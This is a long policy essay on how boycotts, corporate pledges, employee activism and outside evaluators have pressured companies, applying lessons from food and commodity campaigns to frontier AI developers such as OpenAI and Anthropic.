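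Companies disagreed about the second delay. Nestlé and Ferrero, which had already spent money on tracing their supplies, were among those that urged the EU to keep to its timetable. Mondelez, another chocolate maker, asked for another postponement. This is the split that Lyon and Salant describe, but the companies that were ready still failed to prevent the delay. A delay also puts companies that invested early at a disadvantage, because they have paid for a year or two of compliance that their rivals avoided.

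### Nestlé and infant formula

Egorov and Harstad contrast the Nestlé boycott with the Brent Spar. Campaigners accused Nestlé of marketing infant formula to mothers in poor countries, where many had to mix it with unsafe water. Egorov and Harstad write that the boycotters had little success for more than a decade, until regulators in many countries stepped in. They attribute this to Nestlé's dominance of its industry, and expect regulators to settle disputes in other industries with a dominant company.

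The boycott of Nestlé over its marketing of infant formula began in the United States in 1977. It led to a Senate hearing the next year, after which the World Health Organization (WHO) took up the issue. In 1981 the WHO's member states adopted a code on marketing breast-milk substitutes by 118 votes to 1, with the United States opposed. Nestlé agreed in 1984 to follow the code in developing countries, and the organisers called off the boycott. Activists resumed it a few years later, saying that the company was still giving free formula to hospitals.

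The code was only a recommendation, so each government had to write it into law. By 2024 about three-quarters of countries had adopted at least some of it, though far fewer had adopted most of it. The boycott did not permanently change Nestlé's behavior, but it brought the issue to the attention of people who could make rules. That fits Egorov and Harstad's finding that a boycott makes a law more likely when a regulator is present.

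Their explanation for Nestlé's resistance is less convincing, since shoppers in Europe and America could easily replace its coffee and chocolate. Its formula sales were harder for them to reduce because most of the mothers who used formula lived in other countries and were not taking part in the boycott.

### How governments undo private agreements

Governments can also act against a private agreement after campaigners have won it, for example through taxes, as with the soy moratorium. Angela Barbarulo of Greenpeace Brazil told the Associated Press (2026) that it was contradictory for the Supreme Court to recognise the agreement's value while upholding state tax laws that can weaken it. Mato Grosso's soy growers said the ruling confirmed that states may resist private rules stricter than the law. A tax penalty is hard to fight because the agreement remains legal but becomes more expensive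 to keep than to abandon.

Competition law threatens voluntary agreements between companies. Brazil's competition authority investigated the soy traders as a possible cartel, and the advertisers' alliance GARM closed within days of X's lawsuit. Both cases did damage before any final judgment, because companies that join a voluntary scheme to protect their reputation will seldom spend years in court defending it. A company that acts alone faces much less legal risk but has less effect on the industry.

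Legislators can override private choices more directly. In 2018 Iowa, the largest egg-producing state, required grocers that sell cage-free eggs and take part in a federal food programme for mothers and young children to stock conventional eggs as well. A shop there cannot fully keep a cage-free pledge without leaving the programme. Congress could also use federal pre-emption, in which a federal rule overrides state rules, to void state bans on eggs from caged hens. That would leave companies' pledges in place but remove the only enforceable requirements.

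Even then, hens would probably not return to cages quickly. Good Ventures reports that almost all the hen-housing manufacturers questioned at a 2024 trade show said they had stopped selling new cages in North America and Europe. Money already spent on barns may do more to keep hens out of cages than either a pledge or a law.

### When each result is likelier

For campaigners, some loss of support for a law can be worth accepting. Let p₀ be the chance of a law without a pledge, p₁ the chance with one, and v the share of the law's benefit that the pledge would deliver on its own. Ignoring delays, and assuming that any law would work fully, the pledge reduces harm overall if

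v > (p₀ − p₁)/(1 − p₁)

If a pledge cuts the chance of a law from 40 to 38 percent, it needs to achieve only about 3 percent of what the law would to make up for that. In Malhotra's simulation, a weak promise by a whole industry cuts the chance from 68 to 16 percent. That promise would need to achieve about 62 percent of what the law would, and it almost certainly would not. The small effects in the later experiments suggest that most pledges are closer to the first case.

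Corporate agreements are therefore most likely to replace regulation when an entire industry adopts a modest standard that outsiders cannot easily check, particularly if officials and activists accept it as a solution. They are also more likely to do so where a law would be burdensome, because companies will do more to avoid it. The danger is greatest if opponents can later break up the agreement, because the public could then end up with neither the agreement nor the law. Industry-wide agreements reduce demand for a law, but they are also the most open to accusations of forming a cartel.

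A law is more likely to follow when some companies have made a change they cannot cheaply reverse while their competitors have not, and when campaigners have a practical way to get it passed, such as a state ballot or an international body like the one that banned dumping after the Brent Spar. Companies have the most reason to support a law after they have paid for a change and while their rivals are still undercutting them. Campaigners who want a law could include in their original demand that the company publicly support it, because they have more leverage before the company concedes than afterwards.

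## What pressure on AI companies has achieved so far

In January 2026 activists started QuitGPT, the best-known boycott of an AI company, after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a group that supports Donald Trump. The activists promised to end their boycott of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, if the company's executives committed to stop all donations to Trump, the Republicans and "their Big Tech SuperPAC". TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* gave an early figure of 17,000 sign-ups. The campaign grew much larger at the end of February, when OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon.

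### The Pentagon dispute

In 2025 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to build prototypes for the US military, according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, which would remove any stricter limits the developer had set. Anthropic insisted that the military not use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that decide to strike without direct human oversight.

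On 27 February, after Anthropic refused to give way, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced he was designating the company a "supply-chain risk", a label officials usually reserve for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits.

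Many users objected. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app were 295 percent higher on Saturday 28 February than the day before. US downloads of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, rose 37 percent on the Friday and another 51 percent on the Saturday, when Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store. On Monday 2 March, Altman announced that OpenAI would add limits on domestic surveillance to its contract.

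The 295 percent increase means nearly four times as many uninstalls as the day before, but its significance depends on the usual number, which Sensor Tower did not publish. If 1 in 5,000 US users normally deleted the app each day, ChatGPT lost about 0.08 percent of its US app users that Saturday. If 1 in 100 normally did, it lost about 4 percent.

Sensor Tower's other figures suggest a small loss. ChatGPT had about 2 percent fewer daily users in the US than the week before, and its worldwide daily users rose 3 percent on the Monday. US visits to its website were down 17 percent, but that figure seems to compare a Sunday with a Monday, so part of the fall may be the usual weekend dip. Claude's growth rates look large partly because its mobile audience was one-sixtieth the size of ChatGPT's. Even if every new Claude user had left ChatGPT, a 10 percent rise for Claude would have meant that ChatGPT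 lost less than 0.2 percent of its audience.

Claude was also rising before the dispute. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Claude had climbed from 42nd place into the top ten after Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT.

### How many people joined the boycott

QuitGPT's published count grew quickly, but what it covered also changed.

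| Date in 2026 | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| February | 700,000 | People who shared the campaign on social media or joined on its website |
| 2 March | 1.5 million | People who cancelled a subscription, shared a message or signed up |
| Early March | 2.5 million | Website pledges, social media shares and app usage data |
| June | 4 million | Website signatures, social media shares and app usage data |

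*Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* quotes an appeal that includes the 700,000 figure, and the campaign explained on its website at the time what it was counting. The later figures come from Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT': AI boycott surges after OpenAI-Pentagon military deal* (2026), The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* and Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

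None of these figures is a count of people who stopped using ChatGPT, though some news reports treated them that way. Someone who shared a post but kept the app would count, and someone who signed the pledge, shared it and deleted the app might count three times. Part of the jump from 1.5 to 2.5 million may also come from adding app usage data, which the earlier descriptions did not mention.

The organisers' own estimate of cancelled subscriptions is far lower. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information, they claim 4.5 million participants but about 200,000 cancellations. Psst.org did not verify either number. At $20 a month, 200,000 subscriptions are worth $48 million a year. Alberto's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* puts OpenAI's annualised revenue in late 2025 at more than $20 billion, so the loss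 would be about 0.2 percent of revenue.

A lasting effect that small would be hard to detect, because ChatGPT was already losing ground. According to Alberto, its share of the US market for chatbot apps fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent in January 2026, before the boycott had much support. TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at 'all-time low'* later reported that ChatGPT's share of the visits chatbots send to other websites had hit a record low, but Google had meanwhile built its rival Gemini into Android, Chrome and its search engine. There is no good evidence that the boycott permanently reduced ChatGPT's use or OpenAI's revenue.

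### Why OpenAI changed the contract

OpenAI announced the amendment three days after the deal, too soon for cancelled subscriptions to have hurt the company much, but the deal had damaged its image immediately. Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, attributes the amendment to public backlash, including the boycott and an open letter from OpenAI and Google employees. This resembles the boycotts that King studied, in which news coverage predicted concessions better than investors' reactions did.

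The boycott may still have mattered less than pressure from staff or outside critics. Some OpenAI researchers objected publicly, and lawyers pointed out gaps in the contract. The Pentagon also had little reason to refuse the change. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Altman asked for it, and quotes a Pentagon official who said the new wording showed that the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place." All of this happened over one weekend, so nobody can say how much each kind of pressure contributed. QuitGPT's rally at OpenAI's headquarters, planned for 3 March, came too late to have caused the announcement.

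The amendment was also a small concession compared with QuitGPT's demands. By then the campaign wanted an end to the donations and a refusal to supply AI for mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons, but OpenAI offered only new wording on surveillance.

### Whether the new terms bind the Pentagon

According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the text added to the contract says that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". It also covers personal data that the government buys, such as phone location records, which the original contract could have left unprotected because it mentioned only "private information". In Nolan's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the change "a significant improvement" on surveillance but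 notes that it does not address autonomous weapons.

Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law, doubts that the wording would stop much. If an analyst used the system to study a foreign network and it produced a list of the Americans in contact with that network, the Pentagon could argue that this was not intentional surveillance of Americans. The new text also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", and the Pentagon is usually the first to decide what those laws allow. The digital rights group EFF calls such phrases "weasel words".

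OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so a later change would not loosen the limits. It also says that it runs the models on cloud servers with its own safety systems, which could block a forbidden request, and that it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) disputes the first answer, at least for weapons, because the published text only describes the Pentagon's current directive and does not make it part of the contract. Tillipman thinks the second answer may be the best protection available, since it works before the harm occurs. Ending the contract would come too late and might not be possible. She cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before the military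 had a replacement.

Outsiders cannot check which terms are in force. Axios reported that the two sides had agreed on the amendment but not yet formally signed it. In September 2026 Biddle published contract documents that The Intercept had obtained through a lawsuit, many of them heavily redacted. One contained a request for OpenAI to provide a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that this was a draft and that it had rejected the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the final version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. A related document dates from 6 February, before the dispute, so the clause does not show that OpenAI broke its promise of 2 March. Outsiders also cannot inspect a classified network, whereas animal groups can at least look for caged eggs in a company's shops.

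### Employees

Employees of AI companies have won the clearest concession on military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew its contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

Google's concession did not last. The company dropped the ban on weapons from its principles in February 2025 and agreed that same year to build its military prototype. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes Google and its three rivals as having close relationships with the military. The concession also did not stop Maven, which other contractors took over. Tillipman reports that Palantir's Maven system now runs Claude and, according to the *Washington Post*, has used it to propose targets in Iran.

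Staff had this influence because they were hard to replace. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, cites research by Haydn Belfield, who attributes the success of such activism to a shared culture and the short supply of AI talent. A company loses only a small monthly payment when a customer leaves, but it may need months to replace an experienced researcher, who meanwhile helps a competitor. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board that had dismissed Altman resigned, and he returned within a week. However, they were defending their chief executive, and a threat to leave over a contract is harder to organise because fewer people feel strongly about it.

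The same kind of pressure failed against Project Nimbus, a contract for Google and Amazon to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Workers at both companies published an anonymous letter asking their employers to cancel it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's contract prevents it from withdrawing its services. Google would therefore have had to break the contract to leave Nimbus, whereas it could leave Maven by letting an agreement expire. Google was also willing to lose some of the protesters, and in April 2024 it dismissed dozens of workers after sit-ins at its offices.

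Almost 500 OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position in the 2026 dispute, according to Townhall. Some OpenAI staff also wanted independent lawyers to review the full contract. OpenAI amended the surveillance terms but kept the deal. Reis had noted signs that workers' resistance to military contracts was weakening, so the letter may show that this resistance has partly recovered.

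Staff can influence what their own company does, but a rival may then do the work instead. Tillipman quotes Altman telling employees that at least one other developer, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." Leaving in protest is also less attractive when all the leading developers work with the military.

### Campaigns about safety

The Midas Project, an American nonprofit whose founder came from animal advocacy, tried to copy the cage-free campaigns. Its first major target, in 2024, was Cognition, a start-up that sells an AI agent for writing software. The Midas Project demanded that Cognition publish a safety policy based on testing its product for dangerous abilities, as most leading developers had already done. The founder said the group had to start small, and that Cognition was "small enough that they can't afford to ignore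 this."

The choice fits Baron and Diermeier's advice to pick a target likely to yield but, as one commenter objected, Cognition seemed to build mainly on other companies' models, so a victory would do little about the most capable systems. Another doubted that a company selling to businesses would care much about its public image, and suggested reaching its employees, investors and regulators instead. The founder replied that animal groups had done especially well against catering companies, which also sell to institutions, because a single hospital or university can take away a large contract.

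The campaign does not appear to have won its demand. Cognition's *Acceptable Use Policy* sets rules for customers and recommends that they have people review the agent's code, but it is not a policy on how Cognition itself tests for danger.

The Midas Project later began monitoring whether companies kept their promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies told the British and South Korean governments that they would adopt policies for evaluating severe risks from their models. The Midas Project (2025) found that most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not done everything they promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with published policies, out of twenty that had made the commitment by then. Meta is among the twelve, so a company could publish a policy without keeping its whole promise. There is no evidence that the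 monitoring changed what any company did.

Published rankings put similar but broader pressure on companies to catch up with their best competitors. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, graded seven developers in July 2025 and gave none of them more than a C+. Such comparisons could start the race to the top that Baron and Diermeier describe, but so far nobody has shown that an AI developer has lost customers, staff or investment because of a low grade.

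Other protesters have asked for much more. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's office in London and asked the company to promise to stop releasing new frontier models if its competitors also stopped. Both strikes attracted press coverage, but neither company agreed. Shareholder proposals on AI asked for far less and have also failed.

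On 9 September 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a boycott of all generative AI. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) asks developers to stop building, or at least deploying, AI that people cannot trust to follow instructions. He would lift the boycott if they "get their house in order". No developer has agreed. People who join QuitGPT can switch from ChatGPT to Claude or Gemini, but people who join Marcus's boycott have to give up all of them, and no company gains customers by conceding first.

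QuitGPT's organisers have since moved towards pressuring politicians. On 10 August 2026, more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office, in a protest that QuitGPT organised with the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. Police arrested 13 of the students after two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). The protest was part of a series in more than 20 states that called on politicians, not OpenAI, to "Dump Big Tech".

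The organisers began by asking donors to stop giving, and now also ask politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Brockman and other technology investors that opposes much AI regulation. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* lists more than 50 supporting organisations, and its signatories include Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan. Markey already had AI bills that the fund might well oppose, so he probably gave up little by signing the pledge. Signing up politicians whom the fund wants to support would be a greater success.

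### A study of 43 disputes

Pi and colleagues compare a much wider range of conflicts over AI. They found 87 candidates in a database of AI incidents, two earlier studies and news reports. They kept cases in which identifiable people made a specific demand of an identifiable company or public body, and stopped adding cases at 43, when they found nothing of a new kind in further ones.

Demands came from four groups: individuals harmed by a system, public-interest groups, workers and professional bodies, and regulators. Individuals usually complained or sued after a loss, while workers more often acted before any harm had occurred, as at Google.

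Institutions responded in six main ways: they denied responsibility, denied or played down the harm, tried to limit who could challenge them, defended the system as the best choice, withheld information, or made small or slow concessions. For example, when a customer complained that Air Canada's chatbot had misled him, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. When disabled people in Idaho challenged a formula that had cut their care budgets, the state called the formula a trade secret. The challengers won a settlement in 2017, but the state had not fully carried it out by 2026.

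Five conditions shaped the results: how clearly people could trace the harm to an institution, how visible and united the challengers were, what the institution would lose by changing, whether anyone could enforce a decision, and how the challengers framed the problem. Pi and colleagues argue that strength in one does not make up for weakness in another.

Four disputes ended within a year because the harm was obvious and the institution had an easy alternative. In one, the British government dropped the algorithm that had set students' A-level grades in 2020 and used teachers' assessments instead. The campaign against Project Nimbus and the 2023 open letter asking developers to pause work on the most powerful models both failed despite wide publicity. The harms they warned of lay mostly in the future, and their demands threatened important business interests. Authors who sued Anthropic over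 pirated books had a court that could enforce their claim, and they won a $1.5 billion settlement.

The study's 43 cases help show what campaigners can expect, but unlike King's boycott data, they do not support even a rough estimate of how often campaigners win. Pi and colleagues chose cases for variety, so a rare tactic can take up as much of the sample as a common one. They also relied on public sources, which leave out quiet complaints and disputes settled in private.

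The five conditions are also explanations Pi and colleagues drew from these same cases, so they still need testing on others. Many of the disputes concern a government agency, hospital or school that was using an algorithm and could go back to its old method. Few involved a demand that a frontier AI developer change how it builds its models.

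## Which findings carry over to a few frontier AI developers

In 2023 a post on an online forum argued that people worried about AI should copy the campaigns that had won cage-free pledges. AI safety had research institutes that advised developers and governments, and a few small groups that protested for a complete halt. Unlike animal advocacy, it had no organisation with permanent staff that kept up pressure on particular companies. The post added that similar pressure had worked on very different industries, as when opponents of the death penalty disrupted the supply of drugs for lethal injections. AI safety had money and animal advocacy had experienced campaigners, so the post suggested that AI groups pay to borrow some of those campaigners.

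Tyler Johnston, who had recently left a job on corporate campaigns at The Humane League and later founded the Midas Project, replied that AI developers might be less likely to give in than food companies. A company gives in when fighting would cost more than conceding, and switching to cage-free eggs has a small, clearly limited cost. A developer that falls slightly behind in AI might lose far more, with no obvious limit. Google had more than 90 percent of the web search market, yet it treated it as an emergency when Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing. If leading in AI is worth as much as the developers believe, a campaign would have to do enormous damage to change their minds.

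The post's author replied that the race also makes developers easier to hurt, because anything that slows a company by a few months becomes a serious threat. Johnston said he hadn't thought of this and was now much less certain of his objection.

### Losing money and losing time

Which of them is right depends on what the campaign takes away. Suppose that meeting a demand delays a developer's next model by D months, and that each month of delay costs it v dollars. If it refuses, the campaign costs it M dollars in lost business and delays it by d months, for instance because researchers leave. The company should concede if

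M + d × v ≥ D × v

Suppose a movement demands extra testing that would delay a company by half a month, and each month of delay costs the company $1 billion. Conceding would then cost $500 million. The 200,000 cancelled subscriptions that QuitGPT's organisers claimed would be worth $48 million a year, or about a tenth of that. If a month of delay cost $10 billion, they would be worth about a hundredth of the cost of conceding. Lost sales therefore matter less as the race becomes more valuable, as Johnston first argued. But if refusing would delay the company by three-quarters of a month because staff quit, conceding is better in both cases, since the costs of the two delays rise in proportion.

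These values of v, D and d are invented. Still, the formula suggests that campaigners should look for demands that would delay developers only a little and threats that would delay them a lot. Johnston's objection hardly applies to a demand that causes no delay, such as publishing the results of tests a company has already run.

### The argument for leaving it to governments

Some people think campaigners are pressing the wrong institutions, because only governments can restrain the developers. Barnett (2026) supports this view in *The Closing Window*, arguing that a country that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, so lasting restraint requires countries to be able to check on one another. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which inspectors could find and monitor. But the finished model can run on a few chips, and nobody has a reliable way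 to prove that its owner has deleted every copy. Restraint would therefore have to begin before training, with chip tracking, inspections and penalties for cheating, and a boycott cannot secure inspections of data centres in other countries.

Karpf adds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that companies in a commercial race should not set its speed. Some of those companies' leaders want governments involved too. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that government should be able to block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

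Governments may not want to constrain AI companies, however. Chesterman (2025) writes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that most states outside the European Union have been wary of new AI laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage. Reis argues that states often have more to gain from relying on powerful companies than from constraining them. Barnett expects the companies to lobby against restraint as they grow richer. Much the same situation first led American environmental campaigners to pressure companies directly.

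Barnett's argument is strong where the aim is to stop anyone, anywhere, from training a very dangerous system. It gives little reason not to press one company to publish its tests or turn down a contract, because neither step needs a treaty.

### Customers and executives

Boycotts work better when customers can easily switch, and moving from ChatGPT to Claude takes a few minutes. That makes the AI market more like the petrol market than one with a single dominant seller, although QuitGPT has done OpenAI no visible lasting harm.

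Easy switching helps a campaign only if some rival behaves differently. A user who dislikes one company's military contract may find another that has refused it, but someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast gains nothing by moving to a rival that is going just as fast. A company that slowed down would eventually offer a weaker product.

Developers also sell to businesses. A firm that has built its software around one model must retest that software before switching, so it switches less readily than an individual user, but its contract is worth much more. The campaigns over paper and catering suggest that a few large buyers could achieve what thousands of individuals cannot, though for AI this is only an analogy so far.

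Government customers have pushed for looser limits on AI use, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. Campaigners who want stricter limits may have to compete with the government for influence over developers.

Founders' voting control blocks most pressure from investors, and an owner with other sources of money can absorb a huge loss of revenue, as happened at X. But control also lets executives act on their own convictions. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published about two months before Anthropic's shares began trading, committed the company to admitting outside evaluators and called for the whole industry to slow down. Karpf notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably.

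Supermarket executives did not warn the public about caged eggs, but several AI executives say publicly that their products could cause a catastrophe. Campaigners therefore have less need to persuade them that the danger is real, and more need to assure them that their rivals will act too. Public warnings are easy to make, though, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. If that is true, the company could at least bear a short delay, but this is its own account.

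### Staff, when AI does more of the work

Employees have won the clearest concessions from AI companies so far, because experienced researchers are scarce. Amodei describes recruits applying a quieter version of the same pressure. When they say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is the race to the top from Baron and Diermeier's model, with job applicants in place of activists. His account is plausible, though he has an obvious interest in believing it.

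Staff may be losing this power because AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers. Amodei says progress has sped up since about the summer of 2026 mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

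Barnett warns governments that restrictions on human researchers would achieve far less once AI systems could do the research themselves. Strikes should weaken for the same reason, since d in the formula above shrinks as a company learns to manage without the people who walk out. For a while strikes could instead become more powerful, because the few people who direct the AI systems may be harder to replace than the engineers who used to write the code. Nobody has tested either idea with a large walkout. If staff are losing power each year, campaigns that depend on them should start soon.

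### Chips, cloud computing and borrowed money

Developers depend on suppliers even more than on staff. According to Barnett, a small number of factories make virtually all advanced AI chips, using equipment and memory from a handful of other companies. In principle, these suppliers are better secondary targets than the soy traders were, because a developer could not buy elsewhere if all of them refused to sell to it.

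Suppliers to the frontier developers also have much more to lose than the soy traders did. The traders could refuse soy from newly cleared land and buy plenty from other farms. A chip maker that refused the frontier developers would lose some of its best customers. Chip factories also sell little or nothing directly to shoppers. Cloud providers have a further reason to resist, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft would be hurting their own investments in Anthropic and OpenAI.

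Pressing lenders looks slightly more promising. Research on coal suggests that banks have the most influence when a loan is very large and hard to replace, which describes the loans for many new data centres. OpenAI, which is still private and needs large sums, should be more exposed than Anthropic, which has just sold shares to the public. But the argument for pressing lenders rests entirely on analogy, and the banks in the coal study were leaving an industry that many of them expected to decline, while few lenders expect AI to decline.

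### A few leaders, with others close behind

Companies are easier to monitor when a campaign has only a few targets. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four of the leading developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) each gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models. Too many companies buy eggs for a comparable exercise to cover them all.

A small group of companies can also make joint promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports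 that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Unless it becomes binding, the accord resembles the kind of agreement that seems most likely to replace a law, because it covers the main companies, requires fairly little and is hard for outsiders to check.

When only one company concedes, its rivals can take the business, as they did after Google left Project Maven and after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. A buyer with three or four capable suppliers loses little when one refuses, so the refusal mostly changes which company does the work.

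Any agreement among American companies would leave out some competitors, including the Chinese makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In April 2026 DeepSeek said its V4 model was three to six months behind the frontier, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

That gap limits how much the leaders can slow down by themselves. If they are three months ahead and everyone else continues at full speed, they can stop for three months, or work at half speed for six, before the others catch up. Amodei hopes that slowing down could give safety research an extra year or two. By this arithmetic, the followers would have to slow down as well, and his plan includes trying to reach agreement with China and other authoritarian governments. The leaders could slow down more by themselves if the followers depend on copying them, or if unreleased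 models put the leaders further ahead than public comparisons suggest.

Joint action also carries a legal risk, because competition law usually forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back a product. The developers are in a weaker position than the advertisers who left X, since those advertisers were its customers, not its rivals. An article in Lawfare argues that legal uncertainty alone discourages developers from cooperating on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. Amodei also calls some useful kinds of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. As with the soy traders and the advertisers' alliance GARM, a win in court might come too late to save an agreement on AI.

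The government that could offer legal protection is also a military customer, and it sponsors the accord that is supposed to keep developers careful. It could protect an agreement on testing while attacking one that restricted what it wanted to buy.

### Who could check a promise

Johnston also worried in 2023 that campaigners had nothing precise to ask for. Food companies readily say they are committed to animal welfare but are reluctant to promise to meet a named standard. A developer might likewise agree to outside audits without saying who would test which models, or how. Johnston wanted a trusted body to approve the tests and the testers, so that a company could promise in advance to use whatever that body approved. Before chicken campaigners knew which breeds were best, they had similarly got companies to promise to use breeds that a certifier would approve after further research.

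METR comes closest to being such a body, and the terms it works under improved during 2026. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that the company's communications and legal team had to approve. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but changed none of its conclusions.

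On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The six evaluators received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

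METR published its first results under the new arrangement on 5 November. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but publicly disagreed about the early warning threshold. An auditor beholden to the company would probably have avoided doing so. Readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. But METR was free to disclose the redactions and to describe in general terms what was missing.

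According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for these assessments, so it avoids the conflict of interest that factory and forest auditors have. But it accepts free use of the models, and it needs the company's permission to look at anything private. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, it has close social ties to people at AI companies (which METR discloses), and Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

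Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published the details, and METR's public disagreement partly answers the objection about independence. The objection about authority still stands, because METR has nothing like the unions' right to arbitration under the Bangladesh Accord. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to admit evaluators, and such a law could fix this.

Competent outsiders can now see inside at least two developers, which was not true in 2023. There is still no common set of tests that a pledge could cite, and no separate body decides which evaluators are good enough. A campaigner who asks for "independent evaluation" today would therefore have to write the standard into the demand.

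### Three demands compared

The table applies these conditions to three demands of increasing difficulty. "E" marks a judgment based mainly on what has happened at AI companies, and "A" marks one based mainly on analogy with other industries or on general reasoning.

| | Publish safety tests | Refuse one kind of military use | Pause if rivals pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the company | Low if it already runs the tests (A) | Lost contracts and possible retaliation (E) | Almost nothing until rivals pause, then potentially very high (A) |
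| What rivals gain if one company agrees alone | Little (A) | The contract (E) | Nothing, because the promise is conditional (A) |
| Likeliest source of pressure | Large customers and comparison with rivals (A) | Staff (E) | Governments, with support from staff and executives (A) |
| Can outsiders check? | They can see what a company publishes, but not what it leaves out (E) | Hardly at all on classified networks (E) | Not yet, especially across borders (A) |
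| Record so far | Many companies have published safety policies, but most of the first sixteen to promise them fell short (E) | Google left Maven but later dropped its ban on weapons work; Anthropic kept its limits (E) | Google DeepMind did not agree to a similar demand in 2025; a leading developer has since said it would expect to join a verified pause (E) |
| Chance of a lasting concession | Fairly good (A) | Uncertain (E) | Poor without government help (A) |

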